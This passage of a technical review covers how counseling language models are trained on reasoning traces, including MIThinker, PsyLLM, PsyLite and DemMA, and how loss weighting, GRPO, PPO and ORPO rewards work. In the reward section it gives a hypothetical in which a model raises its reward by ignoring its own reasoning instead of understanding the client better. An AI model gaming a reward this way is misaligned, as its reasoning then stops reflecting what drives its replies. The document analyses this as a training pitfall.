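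CounselTrajLM had a higher average score for single replies than nine other Chinese counseling models, at 3.34 out of 5 against 3.24 for the runner-up. The gap was much wider over whole sessions with simulated clients, at 4.70 against 3.82. It is unclear how much the planning contributed, because CounselTrajLM is built on a newer base model than the runner-up, and one of the two judges is from the same GPT-5 family as the model that wrote CounselTrajLM's training sessions.

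### Working backward from a counselor's reply

*MIThinker* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed thoughts that could have led to counselors' replies in transcripts of motivational interviewing, a style of counseling that helps people find their own reasons to change a behavior such as smoking or drinking. The transcripts came from 110 demonstration sessions performed by trained actors and yielded 2,322 pairs, each with a counselor's reply and the conversation before it.

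For each pair, GPT-4o received the conversation, the real reply and a label for the strategy behind it. It wrote, in the first person, what the counselor might have been thinking just before replying. Each thought covers the client's beliefs about the behavior, what they want, what they are trying to communicate, their emotion and how far they trust the counselor, and ends with a reason for using the strategy. GPT-4o wrote 20 thoughts per reply because a counselor could arrive at the same words in different ways. Yang and colleagues call these "oracle thoughts" because the model has already seen the real reply when it writes them.

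To decide which thoughts to keep, they had GPT-4o reply to the client twice, once with the thought and once without it. An embedding model measured how similar each reply was to the real one. The rule is to keep thought z if:

sim(y_z, y) > sim(y_0, y)

Here y is the real reply, y_z is the reply written with the thought, and y_0 is the reply written without it.

Suppose the counselor actually told the client who cancelled on friends, "You feel you let them down, and it keeps happening." The table shows the rule applied to invented replies and similarity scores.

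| Thought | GPT-4o's reply | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Could you suggest coffee with just one of them?" | 0.40 | Score to beat |
| The client is ashamed; reflect this | "You feel bad about letting them down again." | 0.75 | Keep |
| The client resents the friends; reflect this | "It sounds like they put pressure on you." | 0.35 | Revise |
| Revised: the client is annoyed with themselves | "You're frustrated that you cancelled again." | 0.55 | Keep |

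When a thought fails, a model compares the resulting reply with the real one, criticizes the thought and rewrites it, up to five times. In total, 31,444 thoughts passed, an average of between 13 and 14 per reply. A typical thought has about 300 tokens, while the reply it explains has 28.

The rule avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but it makes the standard depend on how well GPT-4o does without help. If the plain reply had scored 0.80, the thought about shame would have failed because it scored only 0.75. The rule also treats the real reply as the only good one. A thought that led GPT-4o to ask what happened before the client cancelled might fail, even though the question is sensible.

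### From thoughts to a counselor

MIThinker itself is a small Llama 3 model with three billion parameters, which Yang and colleagues trained in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, it learned to reproduce the oracle thoughts from the conversation alone. In the second, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, it wrote its own thoughts and received a score for each, made up of three parts:

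- 1 point if the thought has all the required components
- up to 1 point for agreeing with an oracle thought on the strategy and the five assessments of the client
- up to 1 point from a general reward model that judges how reasonable the thought is

A complete thought that agrees with the oracle on four of the six items and gets 0.8 for reasonableness would score 1 + 0.67 + 0.8 = 2.47. The score does not depend on the replies.

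MIThinker writes only the thought. A larger model, either GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B, then writes the reply from the thought and the conversation. MIThinker therefore models p(z | x) and the larger model p(y | x, z), so a developer can replace the larger model without retraining MIThinker.

The researchers tested this combination on 190 clients simulated by GPT-4o, and counted a session as a success if the counselor brought out the client's motivation to change. They compared it with a plain prompt, a chain-of-thought prompt, a prompt that selects a strategy first, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and two more elaborate systems, DIIR and CAMI. DIIR retrieves strategy rules learned from past sessions. CAMI, from several of the same researchers, uses separate modules to assess the client, explore topics, choose a strategy and reply.

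| Counselor | Success (Llama 3 70B) | Seconds per turn | Success (GPT-4o) | Seconds per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 30.5% | 2.0 | 31.5% | 1.6 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 33.2% | 4.2 | 33.2% | 2.9 |
| R1-distilled model | 33.2% | 4.9 | n/a | n/a |
| DIIR | 35.2% | 9.8 | 34.7% | 6.8 |
| Strategy prompt | 42.1% | 5.8 | 37.9% | 4.9 |
| With MIThinker | 49.5% | 5.3 | 46.8% | 4.8 |
| CAMI | 51.1% | 47.3 | 53.1% | 32.8 |

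With Llama writing the replies, MIThinker's thoughts led to 14 more successes than the strategy prompt, and with GPT-4o they led to 17 more, in about the same time. CAMI had even more successes but was seven to nine times slower. Running its modules in parallel would cut its time to about 20 seconds. With GPT-4o, CAMI's advantage was largest for clients whose motivation involved relationships. It succeeded with 70% of them, compared with 45% for MIThinker. With Llama, both succeeded with 45%.

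The R1-distilled model was trained on a reasoning model's own traces, yet it did no better than a chain-of-thought prompt. Yang and colleagues suggest that its training data did not cover this kind of counseling. The model made about one reflection for every four questions, whereas the Llama counselor with MIThinker made slightly more reflections than questions, as human counselors did in high-quality sessions. Access to hidden traces may therefore help counseling developers only a little if most of those traces concern other tasks.

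A GPT-4o judge also rated the sessions from 1 to 5 on four aspects of motivational interviewing. GPT-4o with MIThinker scored between 3.07 and 3.17, clearly below the human sessions, which scored between 3.88 and 4.19. The paper nevertheless calls the results comparable to high-quality human sessions.

Counseling experts rated the thoughts in 60 contexts. They judged 71% to 79% of the oracle thoughts' assessments of the client accurate, depending on the item, and 72% to 81% of MIThinker's. The difference was not significant, so the student assessed clients about as accurately as the teacher, although it had no access to the reply. By the experts' ratings, about a quarter of the assessments in the training data were wrong.

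In direct comparisons, experts generally preferred MIThinker's thoughts to those from the chain-of-thought prompt and the R1-distilled model. They sometimes liked the chain-of-thought prompt's thoughts for being short and the R1-distilled model's for sounding more like a counselor's natural thinking.

### Is a reconstructed thought just a rationalization?

Oracle thoughts, like the rationales in DONUT and ESCoT, explain a reply after it has been given. The counselor may actually have asked a question out of habit or to gain time. In a staged session, they may have been thinking mostly about how to demonstrate a technique. GPT-4o wrote 20 thoughts for each reply, and they cannot all be what the counselor had in mind.

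This may not matter for training, because a trace can teach a model to reason usefully even if it doesn't match what the original counselor thought. The results with MIThinker support this, as does the finding by Feng and colleagues that even their lowest-ranked rationales improved a student model. Also, although the training traces were written after the original replies, the trained model writes its thought before the reply. The reply writer receives that thought as input, so it can influence the new reply.

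Hindsight is a more serious problem, because the teacher can put information into the thought that nobody could have had before the reply. When Yang and colleagues gave the reply writer oracle thoughts for sessions held out of training, its strategy matched the real counselor's about 91% of the time, compared with 43% to 44% with MIThinker's own thoughts. The 91% figure is unsurprising, because the teacher's prompt had included the strategy label. A thought could therefore pass the similarity test largely by revealing the counselor's choice, even if it was wrong about the client.

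A low match is not necessarily a failure, since other strategies might have worked equally well, and a chain-of-thought prompt reached only about 30%. The danger is that thoughts written with hindsight teach the student to make unsupported inferences. Suppose the counselor, on a hunch, asks the client who cancelled whether they had been working late. The teacher is given that question and writes that the client seems exhausted. The student then learns to infer exhaustion from two sentences that never mention it, just as ChatGPT inferred Viggo's love of coffee. The rule for keeping thoughts would keep this one, because it brings the generated reply closer to the real one.

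The expert ratings suggest that hindsight did not spoil most of the assessments, but they also show how uncertain these assessments are. One client had interviewed well for a job but did not get it, probably because of a felony conviction, and was thinking of starting a business. The oracle thought described the client as sad, while MIThinker's described them as optimistic. The experts agreed with MIThinker, although the paper's summary of the transcript stresses the client's frustration and disappointment.

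Yang and colleagues also hope that the thoughts will make their counselor easier to interpret. Better replies are not evidence of interpretability, because a thought can be wrong about the client and still help the reply writer choose a good strategy.

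## How is a model fine-tuned on written reasoning?

A developer can fine-tune a model on examples that each contain a conversation x, a trace z and a reply y. Most projects start from the same formula, but they differ in which model writes the trace and whether any model still writes one in live conversations with clients.

### The loss, token by token

The training program measures how badly the model predicts an example with a number called the loss, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it:

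L = − Σ_t log p(z_t | x, z_<t) − Σ_t log p(y_t | x, z, y_<t)

z_t is the token at position t in the trace, and z_<t is all the tokens before it. The notation for the reply works the same way. Each term depends on the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

The first sum trains the model to reason from the conversation, p(z | x). The second trains it to reply from the conversation and the trace, p(y | x, z). Neither sum includes terms for predicting the conversation itself, because the model doesn't need to learn to write the client's messages. In the second sum, z is always the trace from the training data. With a real client, the model relies on its own trace, which may contain mistakes that the training traces did not.

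Traces are usually much longer than replies. In Yang and colleagues' motivational interviewing data, a trace averages 303 tokens and a reply 28. If a developer put both in one sequence, about 92% of the terms in the loss would come from the trace and only 8% from the reply the client reads.

The thought's share of the learning can be smaller than its 92% share of the tokens, because some tokens have a higher loss than others. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that most tokens in long traces have a low loss, and that a minority, often words that mark a turn in the reasoning, provide the main training signal. For example, if the thought's tokens have an average loss of 0.5, because much of the thought follows a set form, and the reply's tokens average 2, the thought contributes 151.5 to the loss and the reply 56. The thought's share of the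 loss is then 73%.

### Masking and reweighting

A developer can change this balance by masking, which excludes some tokens from the loss but keeps them in the input. If the developer masks the thought, the model is still trained to predict the reply with the thought as input, but it isn't trained to write thoughts. Masking the reply instead trains the model only to write thoughts.

Reweighting keeps both parts but changes how much each one counts. For example, the developer can average the loss separately over the thought and the reply, then add the two averages. Each part then has equal weight, and a single reply token counts about 11 times as much as a thought token. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) uses separate averages to train models that screen text for safety, so that the long reasoning doesn't outweigh a one-word label. For models that work with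 images and text, *Balanced Thinking* (2026) gives the trace extra weight at first and reduces it during training.

In *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025) trained five small models on mathematics and question answering, first with the ordinary loss and then with the reasoning masked. An eight-billion-parameter model's combined score for accuracy and format rose from 0.77 with ordinary training to 0.84, mostly because of one set of math problems. Masking the reasoning from the start generally made answers more accurate but damaged the format. On GSM8K, only 59% of outputs were in the required format, compared with almost 100% when the same model learned both the reasoning and the answer.

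A counseling reply is only one of many good options, so extra weight on it also pushes the model harder towards one particular wording.

### Four ways to divide the work

| Design | When a client writes | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace and reply in one output | The model writes a trace, then a reply | Only one model to train and run | The client waits for a trace that may also dominate the loss |
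| Separate model for the trace | One model writes the trace, another the reply | Developers can replace either model | The second model may not follow the trace |
| Trace and reply as two training tasks | The model replies directly, or writes a trace on request | No added wait | The reply does not depend on the trace |
| Traces in training only | The model writes only a reply | No added wait | A clinician has nothing to read |

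ESCoT puts the trace and reply in one output, while MIThinker and DOCTOR are separate models for the trace.

When the trace and the reply are separate training tasks, the model is trained on each conversation twice, once with the trace as the target and once with the reply. The second sum in the loss then uses p(y | x) instead of p(y | x, z). Training on the trace may still improve the reply, because both tasks adjust the same parameters.

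The final design uses reasoning to produce better training examples, as Qi and Inaba did with their session plans. *GRADE* (2026), which trains models to evaluate AI tutors' replies, also found reasoning more useful for creating training data than for judging the replies.

### Passing on one inference or all of them

If a separate model writes the reasoning trace, the developer must decide how much of it to give the model that replies. In *Leveraging Explicit Reasoning for Inference Integration in Commonsense-Augmented Dialogue Models*, Finch and Choi (2024) tested this on everyday conversations. A small model trained on the ConvoSense dataset wrote ten inferences about each conversation, such as what the speaker feels, wants or will probably do next.

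In the implicit version, GPT-3.5 received all ten inferences, with instructions to ignore any irrelevant ones, and wrote a reply. In the explicit version, it first selected the most useful inference, then wrote a reply based on it in a separate call. For the client who cancelled on friends, it might select "I think the speaker is ashamed" and leave out a prediction about next weekend.

Three crowdworkers compared the replies for each of 100 conversations. They preferred the explicit version in 66.7% of judgments for engagement and 63.7% for both specificity and overall quality. The 55.3% preference for naturalness was not significant. Selecting an inference seems to make replies more specific without making them sound much more natural. Some of the benefit may come from the prompts, since the explicit version included ten sample replies that matched the selected type of inference and the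 implicit version had only one sample for each type.

Finch and Choi's results also cast doubt on Chae and colleagues' finding that DOCTOR's rationales improved ChatGPT's replies. Judges preferred plain GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 with DOCTOR in 80.7% of comparisons for overall quality. Finch and Choi had written a new prompt for plain GPT-3.5, and its replies beat those from Chae and colleagues' plain prompt 61.3% of the time. So at least part of DOCTOR's advantage probably came from comparing it with a weak prompt.

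### Why several traces can be better than one

The loss treats the trace in the training data as the only correct one, although many traces could lead to the same reply. Training on several traces per example reduces this problem, and *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (Li, Hessel and colleagues, 2023) showed how much it could help small models.

GPT-3 wrote 30 traces, each with an answer, for every question in three multiple-choice datasets. Between 34% and 45% of the traces, depending on the dataset, ended in a wrong answer and were discarded. A student model with 1.3 billion parameters was then fine-tuned on the rest. The table shows the student's accuracy.

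| Training data | CommonsenseQA | QuaRel | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 63.0% | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| One trace per question | 68.2% | 71.2% | 50.0% |
| Up to 30 traces per question | 67.0% | 83.8% | 67.0% |

On OpenBookQA, training on one trace per question was worse than training on none, while training on many was better than either. Sampling 50 traces per question added little. When the researchers kept only five per question, choosing varied ones helped somewhat, but no selection matched the full set. A student that sees only one trace may have trouble distinguishing the steps that matter from incidental wording.

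These were classification tasks, and Li and colleagues left open whether the method works for generating text. Yang and colleagues, however, also trained on many thoughts for each reply.

Repeating the same traces can also make a model more likely to lose reasoning ability in later training. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, trained a nine-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions to math problems. One version was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. Both then solved about 95% of the test problems. After further training on everyday instructions, the version with repeated solutions solved 86.0%, while the other stayed at 94.8%. A third version was trained on the same 579 problems just as often, but with a new solution each time, and its accuracy did not drop after the further training.

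Five further updates on reasoning data restored nearly all of the reasoning, so it had been suppressed rather than erased. The damage also depended on how training continued. Sheikh had trained an adapter, a small set of added parameters. When he merged it into the model and trained a new adapter on the same instructions, the damage disappeared. Developers who expect to train a counseling model further still have a reason to collect several traces per reply instead of training on one trace repeatedly.

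### Clinical notes for every turn

*DemMA* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distilled clinical reasoning into a model that plays a patient with dementia for research and caregiver training. Five language-model agents produced 2,709 dialogues by determining which memories the patient could recall, planning and writing each conversation, adding actions such as frowning, and checking the result. Dementia experts then reviewed the dialogues.

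Next, the researchers generated a reasoning annotation for each turn. It covers:

- the state of the dialogue
- what the caregiver intends
- which memories the patient can reach
- the patient's emotion and the reason for it
- the patient's action and its clinical explanation

If a caregiver asks what the patient had for breakfast, the annotation might be that the patient can't recall recent events and feels embarrassed, so they look down and answer vaguely. Like Yang and colleagues' oracle thoughts, each annotation explains existing dialogue.

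Song and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model to produce the annotation, the patient's words and the actions together. The loss gives each of the three its own weight:

L = w_p · L_plan + w_u · L_utterance + w_a · L_action

The long annotation therefore doesn't automatically outweigh the patient's short reply. A single model also replaces the agents that produced the data, which reduces the wait between turns.

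Experts gave DemMA 3.70 out of 5 for realism as a patient, compared with 3.10 for a model trained only on the patient's words. Three model judges gave DemMA higher scores, with averages from 4.15 to 4.29. The comparison model was trained without the annotations or the action labels, so the gain might not come from the reasoning. Strangely, the experts still rated that model's actions higher than DemMA's, at 4.0 against 3.5.

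### PsyLLM: diagnosis and therapy in the trace

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Empathy*, trained a counseling model called PsyLLM to reason about diagnosis and therapy before each reply. They made its training data in four steps:

1. They collected 10,097 Reddit posts related to mental health and removed duplicates, which left 8,752. A language model assessed the emotions in each post and planned one to three rounds of conversation, each with a theme.
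2. The model simulated a short exchange, from which the researchers took what the patient said. They added patient messages from two existing datasets, ChatCounselor and CPsyCounD, but left out the counselors' replies.
3. For each message, a reasoning model wrote a trace and a new reply in one output. Its guidance drew on the diagnostic manuals DSM and ICD, and on several schools of therapy, including cognitive behavioral therapy.
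4. The researchers kept a turn only if it passed four checks. The trace had to be complete and use the clinical frameworks, the turn had to fit the conversation, and the reply had to match the trace.

The model wrote the trace before the reply, so the trace, unlike an oracle thought, could not use information from the reply. But the replies no longer reflect any human counselor's judgment.

The resulting dataset, OpenR1-Psy, has 19,302 dialogues averaging 2.6 turns. About 55% take an integrative approach to therapy, 25% a humanistic one and 17% a cognitive behavioral one. The traces average 1,593 tokens and the replies 519, so about 75% of the loss terms come from the traces. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the data for three passes. They put each trace and its reply in one output and did not reweight the loss terms.

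They compared PsyLLM with two general models and two earlier counseling models on messages held out of training. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the responses, and five psychology graduate students scored a random sample of them without knowing which model wrote each one. Each cell shows Gemini's score first and the students' second.

| Model | Comprehensiveness (0–2) | Professionalism (0–4) | Authenticity (0–3) | Safety (0–1) |
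|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsyLLM | 0.90 / 0.99 | 2.21 / 2.33 | 1.44 / 1.62 | 0.95 / 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 / 0.85 | 2.22 / 2.17 | 1.04 / 1.27 | 0.90 / 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 2.16 / 1.88 | 1.06 / 1.25 | 0.83 / 0.81 |
| ChatCounselor | 0.02 / 0.28 | 0.83 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.63 | 0.47 / 0.87 |
| CPsyCounX | 0.01 / 0.12 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.18 / 0.27 | 0.36 / 0.60 |

PsyLLM's lead over the general models was largest in authenticity, while Gemini's scores put GPT-4o slightly ahead in professionalism. The students' overall averages in the paper don't match these columns. Using the stated maximum scores, PsyLLM's average should be 0.65 instead of 0.60 and GPT-4o's should be 0.58 instead of 0.54, but PsyLLM still ranks first.

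The test favored PsyLLM because the test messages came from the same process as its training data. Hu and colleagues also describe the four measures as applying to the trace and the reply together, so a professional-looking trace could have raised PsyLLM's score even when the reply was ordinary.

Versions trained on data made without some of the guidance scored lower. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overall score fell from 0.778 to 0.740 without the diagnostic guidance and to 0.697 without the therapeutic guidance, which suggests that the therapeutic guidance mattered more. But removing guidance changed the replies as well as the traces, and the main experiments do not include a version trained on the same replies without traces, so they do not show whether the reasoning itself helped.

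Small differences between PsyLLM's overall scores mean little. The eight-billion-parameter model trained on all the data scores 0.607, 0.656, 0.757 or 0.778, depending on the analysis. In one analysis, the score fell from 0.746 with 80% of the data to 0.656 with all of it, but that gap is smaller than the spread among the four scores above, which appear to be for the same model.

### Does counseling data without traces erode reasoning?

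Writing reasoning traces for a whole dataset is a lot of work, so a developer who already has a reasoning model might fine-tune it on ordinary counseling transcripts instead. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PsyLite Technical Report* that training on transcripts without traces will make the model's reasoning deteriorate, and that a model trained on the transcripts first and taught to reason afterward will lose counseling knowledge.

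They therefore taught both at once. They gave DeepSeek-R1 the client's message and the counselor's reply from 3,000 CPsyCounD examples, and it wrote a trace for each. They mixed these with 10,000 general examples that already had R1 traces, and fine-tuned InternLM2.5, a seven-billion-parameter chat model, for five passes. They then used preference optimization to train it to give safer answers.

| Test | Original model | PsyLite's model |
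|---|---|---|
| Counseling: comprehensiveness (0–2) | 1.76 | 1.97 |
| Counseling: professionalism (0–3) | 1.89 | 2.83 |
| Counseling: authenticity (0–3) | 2.52 | 2.72 |
| Counseling: safety (0–1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C-Eval, a general exam in Chinese | 78.07 | 76.56 |
| Resistance to unsafe requests (0–10) | 8.72 | 8.93 |

Mixing the data may well have helped keep the loss on C-Eval small. But Ding and colleagues did not train a model on counseling data without traces, or try the two-step orders they warn against, so their experiments do not test the argument. Their safety stage used pairs of answers from a public dataset, and they do not describe adding traces to them. By their reasoning, that stage could also have weakened the model's thinking, but they did not test whether the model still wrote useful traces.

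Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four small reasoning models on questions with explained answers but no separate reasoning traces. Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, stopped writing usable traces on chemistry questions altogether. Their accuracy on those questions rose to between 50% and 57%, so a developer who checked only the answers would have missed the change.

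The loss of traces could also spread to other tasks. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B wrote a usable trace only 60% of the time and answered 80% of problems correctly. When it did write one, it was right 98% of the time. Like Sheikh's results, this suggests that the model could still reason but did so less often.

Some training formats insert an empty reasoning block where a trace is missing, and the model learns to leave the block empty. Twist and colleagues masked that block, which preserved many more traces without any new data. Training on traces from GPT-5 mini worked even better for some models, but Olmo-3-7B then wrote usable traces on only 22% of GSM8K problems. Generated reasoning also helped on a dialogue task in *GRADE*. With reasoning switched on, the tutor evaluator's score on one measure fell from 0.72 to 0.22 after fine-tuning on the original data, and returned to 0.72 when the data included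 generated reasoning.

Ding and colleagues were therefore right to worry, but none of these studies tested counseling transcripts, and the size of the problem varies by model and training format.

### Copying the teacher

Supervised fine-tuning trains the student to imitate the teacher's exact words, including features a developer would rather not keep, such as length. PsyLLM's training replies average 519 tokens, more than twice as long as the patient messages they answer, while the human counselors' replies in Yang and colleagues' data average 28. A long post warrants a longer answer than a spoken remark, but a model trained on such replies might also send several paragraphs to a client who wrote two sentences.

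The student also learns the teacher's mistakes. *VCORE* (2025) points out that distilled traces often contain invented content, and that the ordinary loss gives those tokens the same weight as sound ones. Li and colleagues could discard traces that ended in a wrong answer, but counseling traces can't be checked this way. A student that perfectly reproduced Yang and colleagues' oracle thoughts would have a very low loss, but about a quarter of its assessments would be wrong according to the experts' ratings.

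A fixed format is particularly easy to learn because it appears in every example. Yang and colleagues report that after supervised fine-tuning, MIThinker's thoughts had the intended structure but "limited accuracy". Li and colleagues likewise saw many traces that looked promising until the student model gave the wrong answer in the last few words.

The format can also determine what the model reasons about. Hu and colleagues discarded traces that did not use the diagnostic and therapeutic frameworks, so PsyLLM had few chances to learn when a diagnosis is irrelevant. Given the message about the missed dinner, it might compare social anxiety with depression despite having too little information to consider either.

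## How do rewards and preferences train reasoning and replies?

Supervised fine-tuning depends on traces and replies written in advance. With reinforcement learning, the developer no longer needs an ideal reply to every message, but does need a way to score what the model writes.

### How a score for the reply changes the trace

Write r(x, y) for the reward, a number that rates reply y to conversation x. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average reward as high as possible:

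max E[r(x, y)], with z sampled from p(z | x) and y from p(y | x, z)

E stands for the average over conversations and over the traces and replies the model writes. The reward depends only on the reply. The gradient, which gives the direction in which training moves the parameters, shows why the trace z changes as well:

∇E[r(x, y)] = E[r(x, y) · (∇ log p(z | x) + ∇ log p(y | x, z))]

The same reward multiplies both terms in the brackets, so a high-scoring reply makes the trace before it more likely too.

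In the made-up numbers from earlier, the model recognizes the client's shame 70% of the time, and then gives advice in 10% of its replies. The other 30% of the time, it sees a scheduling problem and gives advice in 80% of its replies. If advice gets a reward of 0 and any other reply gets 1, the average reward is 0.69. The model could raise this to 0.83 by recognizing the shame 90% of the time. It could also reach 0.83 by keeping its reasoning traces as they are and giving advice after only 33% of the scheduling traces. With the second change, the model understands the client no better than before and has only learned to ignore some of its reasoning.

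The reward also doesn't show which part of an output deserves credit. If the model wrongly infers social anxiety but then asks a good question, training reinforces both. Over many samples, such errors should become rarer if they tend to produce worse replies, but the reward doesn't reduce errors that make no difference to the replies.

### How GRPO compares replies

Most of the systems below use GRPO, or group relative policy optimization. The model writes several outputs for the same conversation, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average:

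A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

A_i is the advantage of output i. Suppose the model writes four replies to the client, each after its own trace, and they score 40, 60, 70 and 90. The mean is 65 and the standard deviation is about 18.

| Reply | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "Next time, suggest coffee with one friend." | 40 | −1.4 |
| "I'm sorry, that sounds hard." | 60 | −0.3 |
| "It sounds like you feel bad about letting them down." | 70 | 0.3 |
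| "You feel bad about letting them down. What happened before you cancelled?" | 90 | 1.4 |

Training makes the last two traces and replies more likely and the first two less likely. The advantages depend only on how the scores compare within the group, so scores of 4, 6, 7 and 9 would give the same advantages. Even if all four replies were poor, the best of them would still get a positive advantage. If all four had the same score, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

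GRPO also limits how far the model can move. For each output, it maximizes:

min(ρ_i · A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i)

Here ρ_i is the output's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. With ε set to 0.2, making the best reply more than 20% more likely does not increase the objective further. Developers often add a penalty for the updated model drifting from the one they started with.

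### PPO and ORPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an older algorithm with the same clipping rule. It trains a second model to predict the reward, and the advantage depends on how far the actual reward exceeds the prediction. GRPO replaces the prediction with the group's average reward. This avoids training the second model but requires several outputs for every conversation.

ORPO, or odds ratio preference optimization, learns from pairs of outputs, so it needs no scores and no new outputs during training. Ding and colleagues used it to make PsyLite's answers safer. The method adds a term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

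L = L_SFT − λ · log σ(log [odds(y_w | x) / odds(y_l | x)])

Here y_w is the preferred output, y_l is the rejected one, and λ sets the weight of the new term. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The odds of an output are P / (1 − P), where P is its average probability per token.

Suppose P is 0.5 for the preferred output and 0.4 for the rejected one. Their odds are 1 and 0.67, the ratio is 1.5, and the term before weighting is 0.51. If training lowers the rejected output's P to 0.2, the ratio rises to 4 and the term falls to 0.22. Meanwhile, the first part of the loss still trains the model to write the preferred output.

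If the outputs include traces, P covers the trace tokens too. A 300-token trace then influences P far more than a 30-token reply does, even if the person who chose between the outputs read only the replies.

### What the rewards score

Nearly every reward for this kind of training includes an automated format check for the required markers and sections. The rest of the reward can score the reply, the reasoning trace, or agreement with a reference, such as the strategy a human supporter chose.

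*Empathy-R1* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores the reply but not the content of the reasoning trace. *PEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scores both. *CARE* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) and *STRIDE-ED* (Ji, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compare parts of the trace with reference labels. *Psyche-R1* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) checks answers to exam questions.

| System | Format | Reply or answer | Content of the trace |
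|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy-R1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 for relevance to the post | Not scored |
| PEER | 0 or 1 | 0 or 0.5, compared with a reference reply | Up to 1.5 for three steps |
| CARE | Required | Not scored | 1 if the strategy matches the reference |
| STRIDE-ED | Required, worth 1 | Not scored | 1 each for the right emotion and strategy |
| Psyche-R1 | −1 or 1.25 | −1 to 1 for the exam answer | Not scored |

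MIThinker's reward, described earlier, scores only the thought.

### Scoring only the reply

Empathy-R1 answers long posts from Chinese counseling platforms and forums. Its reasoning trace has four layers: the person's emotions and situation, the causes and beliefs behind them, what the person wants, and a strategy for the reply. Yao and colleagues collected 40,959 questions with 168,470 human replies, but used only 200 examples with traces. DeepSeek-R1 generated each trace to connect a question with its human reply, and a psychology professional reviewed the traces. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these examples to teach it the format, then ran GRPO for 1,000 steps with four outputs per question.

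An embedding model scores the reply. It was trained to place a question close to a counselor's reply and far from stock phrases, replies with the wrong emotion, and replies to other questions. A reply gets a score of 1 if it is close enough to the question. This mainly tests relevance, so a reply that just restates the question might pass.

Twenty members of the public ranked replies from six models for a sample of 100 questions. On questions from the new dataset, they ranked Empathy-R1 first 44.3% of the time. They ranked Qwen3-8B first 16.3% of the time without its built-in thinking and 11.4% with it. The paper's conclusion describes 44.3% as nearly four times the closest competitor's rate, but it is 2.7 times the 16.3% rate. On an older dataset, they ranked Empathy-R1 first 37.5% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 28.0%.

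Yao and colleagues tested the parts of the method by measuring how much each version's replies overlapped with human ones. BLEU-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both replies in the same order.

| Version | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.253 | 0.117 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.249 | 0.092 |
| GRPO only | 0.292 | 0.066 |
| Both, without the four-layer trace | 0.296 | 0.054 |
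| Both, with the trace | 0.314 | 0.045 |

About 70% of the gain in BLEU-1 remained without the four-layer trace, so most of it came from other parts of the training. This comparison comes close to isolating the trace's effect, but nobody rated the replies from the version without it. The paper treats the higher BLEU-1 as closer agreement with experts, but the lower ROUGE-L as a sign of original phrasing. Both metrics measure overlap with reference replies, so if lower overlap can be a good sign, the higher BLEU-1 is weak evidence that the replies are better.

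### Scoring the plan but not the reply

CARE uses the ESConv conversations and their strategy labels. For each supporter message, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a trace with four parts:

- the context
- the client's thoughts about it
- the resulting emotion
- a support plan

Zhu and colleagues discarded traces whose plan did not match the supporter's strategy, which left 8,186 of 12,759 examples for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. They treated the other 4,573 as hard cases and saved them for GRPO, though some may have been hard only because the supporter made an unusual choice.

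The reward is 1 if the format is correct, the four parts appear in order and the plan names the supporter's strategy. Otherwise it is 0. An output with an unkind reply would still earn 1 if it met these conditions. If one output in a group of four succeeds, its advantage is about 1.7 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.6.

Reinforcement learning with GRPO improved the model's choice of strategy, which the reward measured. The model chose the supporter's strategy 28.6% of the time after fine-tuning and 30.3% after GRPO, compared with 26.4% for a model trained on ESConv without traces. BLEU-1 barely changed during GRPO, from 14.93 to 15.01. Three annotators with PhD-level expertise in psychology preferred the final model's replies to those of the model without traces in 84% of comparisons, but they did not compare the versions before and after GRPO.

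Removing any one of the trace's four parts lowered strategy accuracy by less than a point, while removing all four lowered it to 26.3%. The parts seem to overlap enough that the model does nearly as well with any three. Removing all four also removes most of what the reward checks, so the missing trace may not be the only cause of the drop.

The paper's example conversation is harder to interpret. A client who has lost a job feels like an outcast, and the human supporter tells them not to worry too much and to focus on finding work. Zhu and colleagues criticize this reply for downplaying the concern. CARE's reply uses almost the same words, including the phrase "would have spoke up", but Zhu and colleagues praise it for challenging the client's distorted thinking.

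STRIDE-ED uses PPO on everyday conversations about emotional events. Its reward multiplies the parts:

R = format · (1 + emotion + strategy)

Each part of the reward is 0 or 1, so an output in the wrong format gets no reward even if it identifies the emotion and strategy correctly. PPO raised emotion label accuracy from 54.5% to 57.6%.

### Scoring each step and the reply

PEER writes three steps before it replies. It analyzes the conversation so far, infers the person's emotional state from their words and sometimes a photo of their face, and selects a strategy. To train a reward model, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write these steps and replies for 5,467 dialogues. Twenty trained annotators helped mark each step true or false and compare each reply with the original one.

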